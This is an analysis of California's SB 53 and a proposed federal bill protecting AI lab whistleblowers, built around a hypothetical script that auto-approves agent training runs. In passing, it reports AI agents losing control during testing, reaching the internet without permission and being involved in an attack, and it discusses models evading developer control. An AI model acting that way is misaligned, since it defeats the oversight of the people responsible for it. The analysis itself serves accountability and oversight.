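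The danger has to meet a demanding definition. One incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
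- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could mean a large share of a lab's staff or only the few who work on catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide.

The Labor Code chapter's definition of a critical safety incident favors the broader reading. It is slightly wider than the definition that governs a lab's reports to the state, and it covers a theft of model weights even if the theft causes only a loss of property. A security engineer who guards the weights can therefore argue that she is responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident.

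A lab must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. An employee who received a written notice would have some evidence that her employer considered her covered, which a displayed notice would not give her.

| | Any employee, under section 1102.5 | Covered employee, under SB 53 |
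|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | Someone with authority over her, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | The same, but the employee who can investigate must also be covered |
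| Silencing terms | The employer may not use rules or policies to prevent a report | The developer may not use contracts to prevent one either |
| Trade secrets | The law makes an exception for them | The act states no exception |

A covered employee whose lab has broken SB 53 can rely on the act, on other laws that protect her, or on both, because the act's remedies are in addition to those in other laws.

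### What she must believe, and whom she can tell

Both laws protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported, meaning facts that would lead a sensible person in her position to suspect a violation or a danger. The approval log in the training-run example would probably be enough, since no human can read 400 requests and approve each within a second, but a rumor at lunch that "nobody checks the runs any more" probably wouldn't be.

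The anonymous internal channel has a lower standard. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that something is wrong. LawAI points out that an employee who properly uses the channel to report an honest but poorly founded worry may have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovers who she is and punishes her.

A covered employee can also lose protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. The Office of Emergency Services receives the labs' own incident reports, but it isn't on SB 53's list of recipients, so the law doesn't protect her if she reports a dangerous but lawful practice there. She could report a violation to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. SB 53's list does include a "federal authority", but LawAI doubts that the term covers members of Congress. An employee worried about a danger that involves no violation is therefore probably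 safer writing to the Attorney General than to her senator.

SB 53 lets covered employees use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General runs. State law requires the office to keep the names of the caller and her employer confidential during its initial review of a call, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports to the hotline from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival lab can't obtain them by request. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality is therefore too harsh on the hotline.

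Two weaknesses remain. The exemption mentions only reports by covered employees, so a report from another engineer would need some other ground for secrecy. The Attorney General may also pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. He must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the act doesn't require him to consider the risk to the person who made the report.

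### Contracts and trade secrets

Section 1102.5 already barred employers from adopting a rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting violations. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure of a catastrophic danger or a violation of law.

OpenAI's 2024 exit release required the chief operating officer's written consent before anybody disclosed proprietary information. That clause could prevent a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General, so under the ban the company could not enforce it against such a report. The ban would not obviously affect the clause in which employees gave up money that an agency recovered for them, because someone can make a report without being paid for it. It also would not affect a promise not to criticize the company in the press.

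Trade secrets are a more practical problem for employees who aren't covered. An older version of section 1102.5, on the legal site Justia, lets employers act against employees who breach trade-secret confidentiality. Work Lawyers, a California employment firm, wrote in 2026 that the section still does not override genuine trade-secret protections. If an engineer sends the state the approval log along with the lab's training code, the lab might claim that it fired her over the code. Federal trade-secret immunity would help if the lab sued her for the disclosure, but it would not protect her from being fired.

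She can reduce this risk by describing what she saw and attaching as few files as possible. The times when a script approved training runs are very unlikely to be a trade secret, and the Attorney General can subpoena the code later. SB 53's own section has no such exception, so a covered employee who sent the same files would be in a stronger position.

### The anonymous channel

Only large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. LawAI considers the quarterly disclosure the channel's most important feature because it lets the board see what employees are worried about and how managers responded.

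The board doesn't have to act on what it reads. But a director who has received three quarterly reports about an approval script cannot later claim that nobody told her about it, and that might matter to investors or a court.

The act requires a "reasonable" process for anonymous reports, but anonymity is hard to provide. If only four engineers can open the approval log, a report that describes its contents probably came from one of them. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly forbid a company to look for the author. The act also lets the company restrict the process to covered employees, which would make the search easier. It doesn't define "reasonable", so a company might, for example, have its in-house lawyers run the process, although they owe their duty to the company.

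### If the lab retaliates

If the lab fires the engineer two weeks after her report, she can sue. In its guide to the act, *California is instituting new compliance obligations*, the law firm Steptoe interprets SB 53 as giving whistleblowers who suffer retaliation their own right to sue, without having to wait for the Attorney General.

In court, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard), though it need not have been the only one. The lab must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

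The second standard is much higher than the first. Courts don't attach percentages to it, but suppose the evidence leaves a judge 60% confident that the lab would have dismissed the engineer for copying files even if she had never reported anything. The lab would win under the ordinary civil standard but probably lose under SB 53. The difference could decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, which the company attributes to the handling of sensitive information.

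Employees who aren't covered get the same two steps under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in 2022 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw.

A lawsuit can last for years, so a temporary injunction may help the engineer more than an eventual award. A covered employee can ask a court for one as soon as she has reasonable cause to show that the lab violated the act. The judge has to consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. The lab can still discipline her for something unrelated to her claim, so the two sides will probably argue about what counts as unrelated.

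If a whistleblower wins her case, the court can order the lab to pay her legal fees. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, section 1102.5 has provided an equivalent right since 2020, and the employer is liable for damages as well as a civil penalty.

The penalty for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to the current wording in Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*. Other breaches of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. LawAI calls the $10,000 figure meager for companies that by definition earn more than $500 million a year, and it is 0.002% of that amount.

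The penalty might not apply to every case. As written, it applies to violations of section 1102.5, which covers reports of illegal conduct. A covered employee who reported a danger that broke no law would rely on SB 53's own section, which sets no civil penalty. LawAI's general view is that the existing Labor Code remedies extend to such reports, but a lab could dispute that based on the wording.

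Damages are more likely than the fine to deter a lab. If a lab illegally fired an engineer who lost $2 million in equity as a result, and a court awarded her that amount, the lab would pay her 200 times the maximum penalty. LawAI acknowledges that such suits might deter companies where the fine doesn't. But they depend on an employee willing to spend years suing a wealthy company, and a lab could settle quietly with the few willing to do so.

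### The approval script, with the promise in place

The act fits the training-run example well because the lab has broken a specific promise. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" violates SB 53. The engineer who found the script can therefore report a violation of law whether or not she is a covered employee, and she doesn't need to show that any run was dangerous.

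The lab may argue that a human approved every run by approving the script. That defense might defeat the Attorney General's claim for a $1 million penalty, but the engineer should still be protected. She read a published promise of human approval and saw a machine approving requests, so she had reasonable cause even if a judge later accepts the lab's reading.

The lab could also change the promise. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If the lab's leaders deleted the promise on 1 March and published the change on 30 March, an engineer who reported the script on 20 March would have relied on a version the lab had already replaced. She would probably keep her protection, because she couldn't have known about the change. It is less clear whether the lab would have broken any rule after 1 March, since the act doesn't say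 when a modification takes effect.

Some of a developer's promises may be visible only to insiders, because the developer can redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The duty to comply appears to cover the whole framework, including the redacted parts, so an engineer with the full text could report a breach that no outsider would recognize.

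All of this depends on the lab being a large developer. A frontier developer with $500 million in annual revenue or less doesn't have to write a framework, so it has no binding promise to break. It must still report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to, because the $1 million penalty also applies only to large developers.

### The approval script, without the promise

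Now suppose the lab writes in its framework only that it "maintains oversight appropriate to the risk" of its AI agents, and the same script approves the same runs. The engineer can no longer point to a commitment the lab has broken, so her protection depends on what else she knows.

| What she can show | An engineer who isn't covered | A covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| The lab told the public or the state that humans approve every run | Protected, if she reasonably believes the statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk or how the lab manages it | Protected on the same basis |
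| The framework says nothing about risks from internal use | Protected, because SB 53 requires the framework to address them | Protected on the same basis |
| An agent is using unsupervised runs to train a successor that could escape the lab's control | Probably unprotected unless some other law forbids it | Protected, if she reasonably believes this creates a specific and substantial danger on the required scale |
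| The script exists, and nothing more | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |

The last row describes the most likely situation and the most important one for a rule on AI research agents to catch. The engineer knows that nobody is supervising the training runs, but she doesn't know that any run will go wrong, let alone kill or injure more than 50 people in one incident. A lawyer would have to tell her that her evidence of a missing safeguard falls short of showing a specific danger.

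SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. The ban extends beyond published documents, so a sentence in a letter to the state could violate it. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who believed that humans were approving the runs might not have broken it.

California's suit against OpenAI suggests another legal basis for whistleblowing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that misleading statements about the safety of development and testing violate the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If a court agrees, a similar statement by another lab would violate a state statute, and any employee could report it under section 1102.5 even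 if SB 53 didn't apply. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

A lab that promises little limits both its own obligations and what its employees can report. The bill allows this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

### What the state learns about internal use

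SB 53 gives the state some information about models that a lab uses only internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer's framework must also address internal use, including how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company.

Developers must submit these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not separately set how often a lab must carry one out. If a lab's framework calls for one assessment a year, the office may have little to read in the other three quarters.

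The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the Public Records Act doesn't apply to them. Even so, in a joint letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries.

Their worry is reasonable, since a description of how an unreleased model gets around its controls could help an attacker. But confidentiality also keeps the summaries from most of the people who could tell whether they are accurate. If the lab wrote that "trained staff authorize all agent-initiated training", the engineer who found the script would know this was misleading. She would probably never read the summary, though, and the official reading it would not have seen the script.

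An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Engineers could then have compared their employer's claims with what they saw at work, much as they can with the published framework. A shorter summary for the lab's own staff might allow the same check without helping attackers much, but the act doesn't require one.

### What the Legislature cut

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 53's more ambitious predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a system for shutting down dangerous models. A first offense would have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and a repeat offense up to 30%. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offense would have been more than $10 million.

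SB 53 began as a narrower bill, and legislators narrowed it further. The committee's analysis, dated 11 September 2025, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' objections after the committee last approved the bill. Seven of these changes affect enforcement through whistleblowers.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
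| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Three of the four kinds require actual harm |
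| Updating which companies the act covers | The Attorney General could issue regulations | The Department of Technology can only make recommendations |

The loss of audits probably matters most. An auditor who asked to see a year of approvals would have a fair chance of finding the script even if every engineer stayed silent, and an engineer afraid to report it could answer the auditor's questions honestly. Without audits, the act relies more on employees to come forward.

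The cuts may also be why California has a law. The Senate had passed its version 37–0, and Anthropic supported the bill, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Business groups still opposed it or demanded changes. No one can know whether Newsom would have signed the earlier version, but he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill, a year before.

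### The main criticisms

**Contractors** often do the work most likely to reveal a problem. LawAI notes that labs frequently hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A contractor who finds the approval script may still report it to the state, and federal trade-secret immunity covers her too. But if the lab then ends her contract, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly gives her a claim. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. She would have to report before knowing whether a court would agree.

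SB 53's own section also doesn't protect whistleblowers' families. LawAI criticizes this gap, which matters in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. But Work Lawyers points out that section 1102.5 separately protects employees who are family members of a whistleblower, so a lab couldn't lawfully fire an engineer's husband because she reported a violation.

**The scale of the danger** can also disqualify a report about something lawful. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, but serious injuries count too, so an accident likely to kill 49 people and seriously injure two more would. The larger objection is that nobody can estimate such numbers for a new technology, and an employee who can't tell whether her worry qualifies may keep it to herself.

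Business groups also objected to the provision as vague, but unlike LawAI, they expect it to produce too many reports rather than too few. They argued in a letter that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective for a company to know when it is covered. They wanted whistleblower law to stay tied to illegal conduct, which has clearer limits. LawAI's worry seems better founded, because an employee who misjudges the standard could lose her career, while a company that receives an unjustified complaint mostly loses time.

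The requirement of a single incident excludes harm that builds up, such as LawAI's example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times. The listed pathways exclude other dangers too. A covered employee can report the danger that a model will attack a power grid on its own, but not that a human will direct it to do so.

These limits make the provision a poor fit for worries about AI R&D automation. An employee might fear that her lab is handing its research to agents faster than anyone can supervise them, and that a model several generations later will be uncontrollable. The provision covers the danger of a model evading control. But she can't name an incident or a model, and the model may not exist yet, so a court could easily find that the danger isn't specific.

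The last gap is **the limited powers of the agencies that receive reports**. LawAI argues that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear authority to make a company change its behavior, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. If so, a covered employee could report a danger that breaks no law and keep her job, but no agency might act on the report.

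The suit against OpenAI may weaken this criticism. Attorney General Bonta is asking the court to treat unsafe testing as a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the risk such tests pose to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs their value to society. If the court agrees, he could act against some dangerous conduct that no AI statute forbids. The theory is still untested, and the suit applies it to a case in which another company had already suffered an attack.

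The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A lab that builds models for the military might therefore argue that part of its work falls outside the act.

### The first year in force

The act's reach depends on two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has passed the computing threshold. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But Anthropic, in its letter supporting the bill, had described it as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

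The number of covered companies has probably grown since January, because developers keep training larger models. The count of operations also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that started below the threshold can cross it. Affiliated companies' revenue counts too, so a lab in a bigger group can more easily qualify as large.

An engineer might not know whether her employer has crossed the threshold for SB 53 to apply. If it hasn't, the law's special protections don't cover her, even if she reasonably believed it had. Section 1102.5 is less strict because it requires only that she had reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

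The largest enforcement action so far relies on laws older than SB 53. In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack (press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office was also checking whether AI companies in general obeyed California law. The state sued on 16 November under its unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, and IBTimes UK reports that it is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

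The suit also shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. California's Attorney General says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI could therefore have had no duty to report any of these cases to the Office of Emergency Services, unless an agent had also deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

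An employee who saw one of those cases would have had a similar difficulty. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A member of that team couldn't have complained that the company had failed to report a critical safety incident, because there probably wasn't one. If she was a covered employee, she could have reported a catastrophic danger, since an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three pathways the law lists. But she would have needed reason to expect the agents to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, when they had so far only found a way onto the internet.

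She would have been best protected if OpenAI had broken a commitment in its published framework. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If one of those policies was part of the framework, any employee could have reported the breach as a violation of SB 53. She would not have had that right if OpenAI had kept the policy out of the framework.

Penalties under the older law are lower per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one breach of a framework under SB 53. A court may count violations differently, and the state is also seeking an injunction and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more than the fines.

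An employee who responds to Bonta's request for information has somewhat better protection than one who volunteers a concern about lawful conduct. Section 1102.5 covers information she gives to a public body conducting an investigation if she has reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation. She could cite the statute behind the unfair-competition claim. She would still be wise to ask a lawyer first, because OpenAI could dispute both the violation and how she obtained the information.

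The Attorney General's office will need people who can understand what a whistleblower sends. According to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites a Reuters interview with Attorney General Rob Bonta, the office is building internal expertise through a program on AI oversight, accountability and regulation. The examples in the interview were chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors or give instructions about suicide. An investigator can assess those by reading the conversations, but interpreting a training log takes different skills.

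In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It asked the state to amend the act "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company can support more safeguards without supporting more protection for employees who report the company, so the details of any amendment will matter more than OpenAI's general endorsement.

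California hasn't yet had to publish figures on how often employees use SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports he has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing a similar annual report on critical safety incidents.

The Attorney General's published figures only have to cover reports from covered employees. If an engineer outside that group reported the approval script under section 1102.5, her report might not appear. A low figure could therefore mean that labs are keeping their promises, that employees are afraid to report, or that the people who reported weren't covered employees. The act doesn't forbid the state to also publish how many reports came from other employees and how many led to an investigation, which would make the figures more useful.

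## Federal whistleblower bills, and the laws of New York, Illinois, the EU and the UK

California's whistleblower law generally protects only people who work in California. A lab employee in another state who reports a dangerous but lawful practice may have no protection, because no federal statute covers AI workers as a group. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and tend not to cover warnings about AI safety.

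The main attempt to fill the gap is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a House companion, H.R. 3460. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, presents the bill as a response to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage AI workers from going to the federal government.

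### What a worker could report under the federal bill

The bill protects reports on two subjects. One is an **AI security vulnerability**, which is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. A system counts as emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches the state of the art at the time. If an engineer finds that 300 colleagues can copy the weights of her lab's best unreleased model onto a laptop, she could report it even if nobody has stolen them. If only a three-year-old model were exposed, she probably couldn't. The definition is also written for software and data systems, so it may not cover a lapse that exposes only a research idea.

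An **AI violation** is any violation of federal law, including regulations, related to the development, deployment or use of AI. The term also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The name is misleading in the second case, because the bill doesn't make it illegal for a lab to ignore a danger. It only forbids the lab from punishing the person who reports the danger. A lab that fired an engineer for such a report and lost in court would owe her money, but the bill wouldn't require it to fix the problem she had reported.

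The first part of the definition leaves out state law. The lab whose script approves every training run violates SB 53 by breaking its published promise, but it doesn't violate federal law, so a report about the script wouldn't count under this part of the federal bill. A lab that broke the safety accord its chief executive signed with President Trump in September 2026 wouldn't violate federal law either, because the accord is voluntary.

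The engineer might find a federal violation elsewhere, such as in a misleading statement to investors or a false one made to win a federal contract. But she would have to know what the lab had said and to whom.

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants Congress to add a company's failure to follow its own safety and security protocols to the definition. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees described to the press. The change would let any worker in the country report the approval script without having to show that it was dangerous. It would also give companies an incentive to promise less, as SB 53 already does.

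### How dangerous a practice has to be

Unlike SB 53, the federal bill doesn't require a danger that breaks no law to threaten mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its standard, a "substantial and specific danger," comes from the law for government whistleblowers, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

Courts have partly defined what makes a danger "substantial and specific". Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that thin patrols put the public at risk. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be all affect whether a danger is substantial and specific. A harm that would occur only under improbable conditions doesn't count. Chambers later won her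 argument that her warnings about public safety were protected.

A court that applied the same tests to an AI lab would probably protect a contractor who reported that agents were about to get access to a hospital's live systems after disabling similar ones during testing. The harm would be near and fairly likely, and danger to a handful of patients would be enough. An engineer who knows only that nobody supervises the training runs can't say what will go wrong or when, so the federal bill probably wouldn't protect her report, just as California law doesn't.

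The bill's wording creates another obstacle, which its supporters tend to overlook. The text covers a *failure to respond* to a danger, though Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose the danger itself. If an engineer discovers a danger and writes to a member of Congress before her managers hear about it, the lab can argue that it hadn't failed to respond. Even her first warning to her own manager might be outside the definition for the same reason. A court might well read the bill more generously, but until one did, the cautious course would be to tell a manager, give the lab a reasonable time to act, and only then report the danger outside the company. SB 53's provision on catastrophic danger has no such condition.

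The Hugging Face attack shows how the condition might work. An OpenAI employee who knew that on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert, and who thought the decision reckless, could have pointed to a specific response and called it inadequate. To be protected under the federal bill, she would have needed reason to think that the agents posed a substantial danger to public safety or national security. That would be easier to show than the reason to expect a disaster that SB 53 requires, but far from certain, because as far as she knew, the agents had not yet attacked anyone.

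### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and current and former independent contractors, whatever their job, so an accountant who comes across a danger has the same rights as a safety researcher. It applies to any business that pays someone for work, including a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as a frontier lab. An outside safety evaluator paid by a lab might count as a contractor, but an unpaid one would not.

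Former employees need protection from retaliation other than firing. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to shut former employees out of share sales. The bill would make it illegal for a company to do this to someone for reporting a danger to the government, but not to someone who had only criticized the company in a newspaper.

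A worker could report to:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or anyone else at the company whom she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct

Luskin reads the list of agencies as federal, but the wording is only "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which could include California's Attorney General. The list also includes Congress, whose status is unclear under SB 53. It doesn't include journalists, evaluators or the public.

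Workers could also testify or assist in an investigation by Congress or an agency. In every case the worker must have acted lawfully, and a lab would probably use that condition against someone who copied files she wasn't allowed to open. The worker must also reasonably believe what she reports. Luskin describes the standard as good faith, which is easier to meet because a person can sincerely believe something that no sensible colleague would.

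### The Labor Department, and court after 180 days

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The department would handle the complaint under section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, which Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000. That procedure has the same two steps as California's law, with the heavier burden of proof on the company.

A worker who files a complaint loses any anonymity, because the department must notify the employer and everyone else named in it. Under the airline procedure, the department can order the company to take the worker back after a preliminary investigation, and the order stays in effect even if the company objects.

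If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal district court and have a jury trial. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill's six years to bring a claim with the three years under the law for government employees. But the six years apply to the lawsuit, which she can't bring without first complaining to the department. The airline procedure allows only 90 days for that complaint, and the bill doesn't set a different deadline.

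If a lab fired an engineer on 1 March, she would probably have to file by 30 May. If she filed on the last day and the department didn't finish, she could sue from late November, almost nine months after losing her job. If she waited until July to call a lawyer, she might have no federal claim. A separate limit of three years from when she learned the facts could shorten the six-year limit.

### Remedies, waivers and the missing reward

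A worker who won would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. An engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in doubled back pay. The bill doesn't say how to treat equity, a question that would matter more than salary for many lab employees. If the engineer had also lost shares worth $2 million, a court would award her $4 million for them if it counted them as pay, but $2 million if it counted them as an ordinary loss.

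Under the federal bill, no contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive or alter these rights, and an employer couldn't require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. OpenAI's 2024 exit release waived retaliation claims as far as the law allowed, and the bill would not allow such a waiver. SB 53 goes further in one respect, because it forbids a developer to enter into a contract that silences a covered employee. Under the federal bill, such a term couldn't override an employee's rights under the bill, but the employer would face no penalty for asking her to sign it, and an employee who hasn't spoken to a lawyer may still obey it.

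The bill offers no reward, as Legal 500 and Luskin both confirm. Luskin says that Congress usually adds rewards when it passes broad standards for an industry, which it hasn't done for AI. The bill also doesn't impose a fine, so there is nothing for a whistleblower to receive a share of. An employee deciding whether to risk her equity by reporting would expect to lose less under the bill but still gain nothing.

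Whistleblowers can sometimes be paid under other federal laws. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, under which a whistleblower can share in money the government recovers from a fraud. Its example is "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The cases it cites are weak support, because they were the SEC's settled charges against two investment advisers, and a False Claims Act case needs a false claim on the government's own money. The Act might cover a lab that sold a model to a federal agency and lied about how it supervised its agents, but not one that told the same lie with no government customer.

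### Which breaches each law reaches

The two laws overlap less than you might expect from their names. The table applies to a person whose belief is reasonable and who reports to a recipient allowed by the law. The California column includes the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

| What she reports | California today | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer broke a promise in its published safety framework | Any employee is protected | Not by itself |
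| A developer failed to report a critical safety incident to the state | Any employee is protected | Not by itself |
| Weak security could let a thief copy the newest model | Protected if it breaks a legal duty, or if a covered employee can show a catastrophic danger | Anyone is protected |
| Agents could endanger a few hospital patients, and managers ignored a warning | Probably unprotected unless the conduct is illegal | Anyone is protected |
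| A model could escape control and cause $2 billion in property damage, with no threat to people | A covered employee is protected | Doubtful, because property isn't on the bill's list |
| A contractor reports any of the above | No clear protection | Same as for an employee |
| Nobody supervises the training runs, and she knows nothing more | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |

The federal bill is better for reporting dangers and for people whom SB 53 leaves out, while California's law is better for reporting broken promises, which are easier to prove. The bill has no provision displacing state whistleblower laws, and a company can obey both, so a California engineer could probably use whichever suited her case. Having both laws would protect whistleblowers better than either alone, provided Congress didn't abolish the state rules at the same time.

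### The bill's progress

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which has jurisdiction over employment law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, describes a letter in which 22 groups urged that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, though the 2025 bill had already covered them.

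In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips committee work and a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector or explain why the attempt failed.

Many other bills failed the same way. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked requests for unanimous consent in the last week before the election campaign, on subjects from children's online safety to fraud enforcement. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and the other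 may have been Grassley's.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to Kennedy's bill. In Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he argues that Congress should understand the technology better first, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. That argument shouldn't be attributed to whoever stopped the whistleblower bill, but part of it would apply, because Grassley's bill also covers every employer that uses AI. Unlike Kennedy's bill, it doesn't tell any of them how to build or run a system.

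Wider Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

A bill that hasn't passed by the end of a Congress expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027, so a Democrat will chair the committee that has held the bill, and Grassley will lose his chairmanship. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, have been collecting the investigations of AI companies that members of the new Congress promise.

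*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44. If every Democrat and all three of the bill's original Republican sponsors were still there and voted for it, it would have 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Passage is therefore plausible, and other Republicans may well support the bill. The remaining chance before January is the defense bill, where the amendment has to compete for space with new limits on chip exports to China that House leaders of both parties support.

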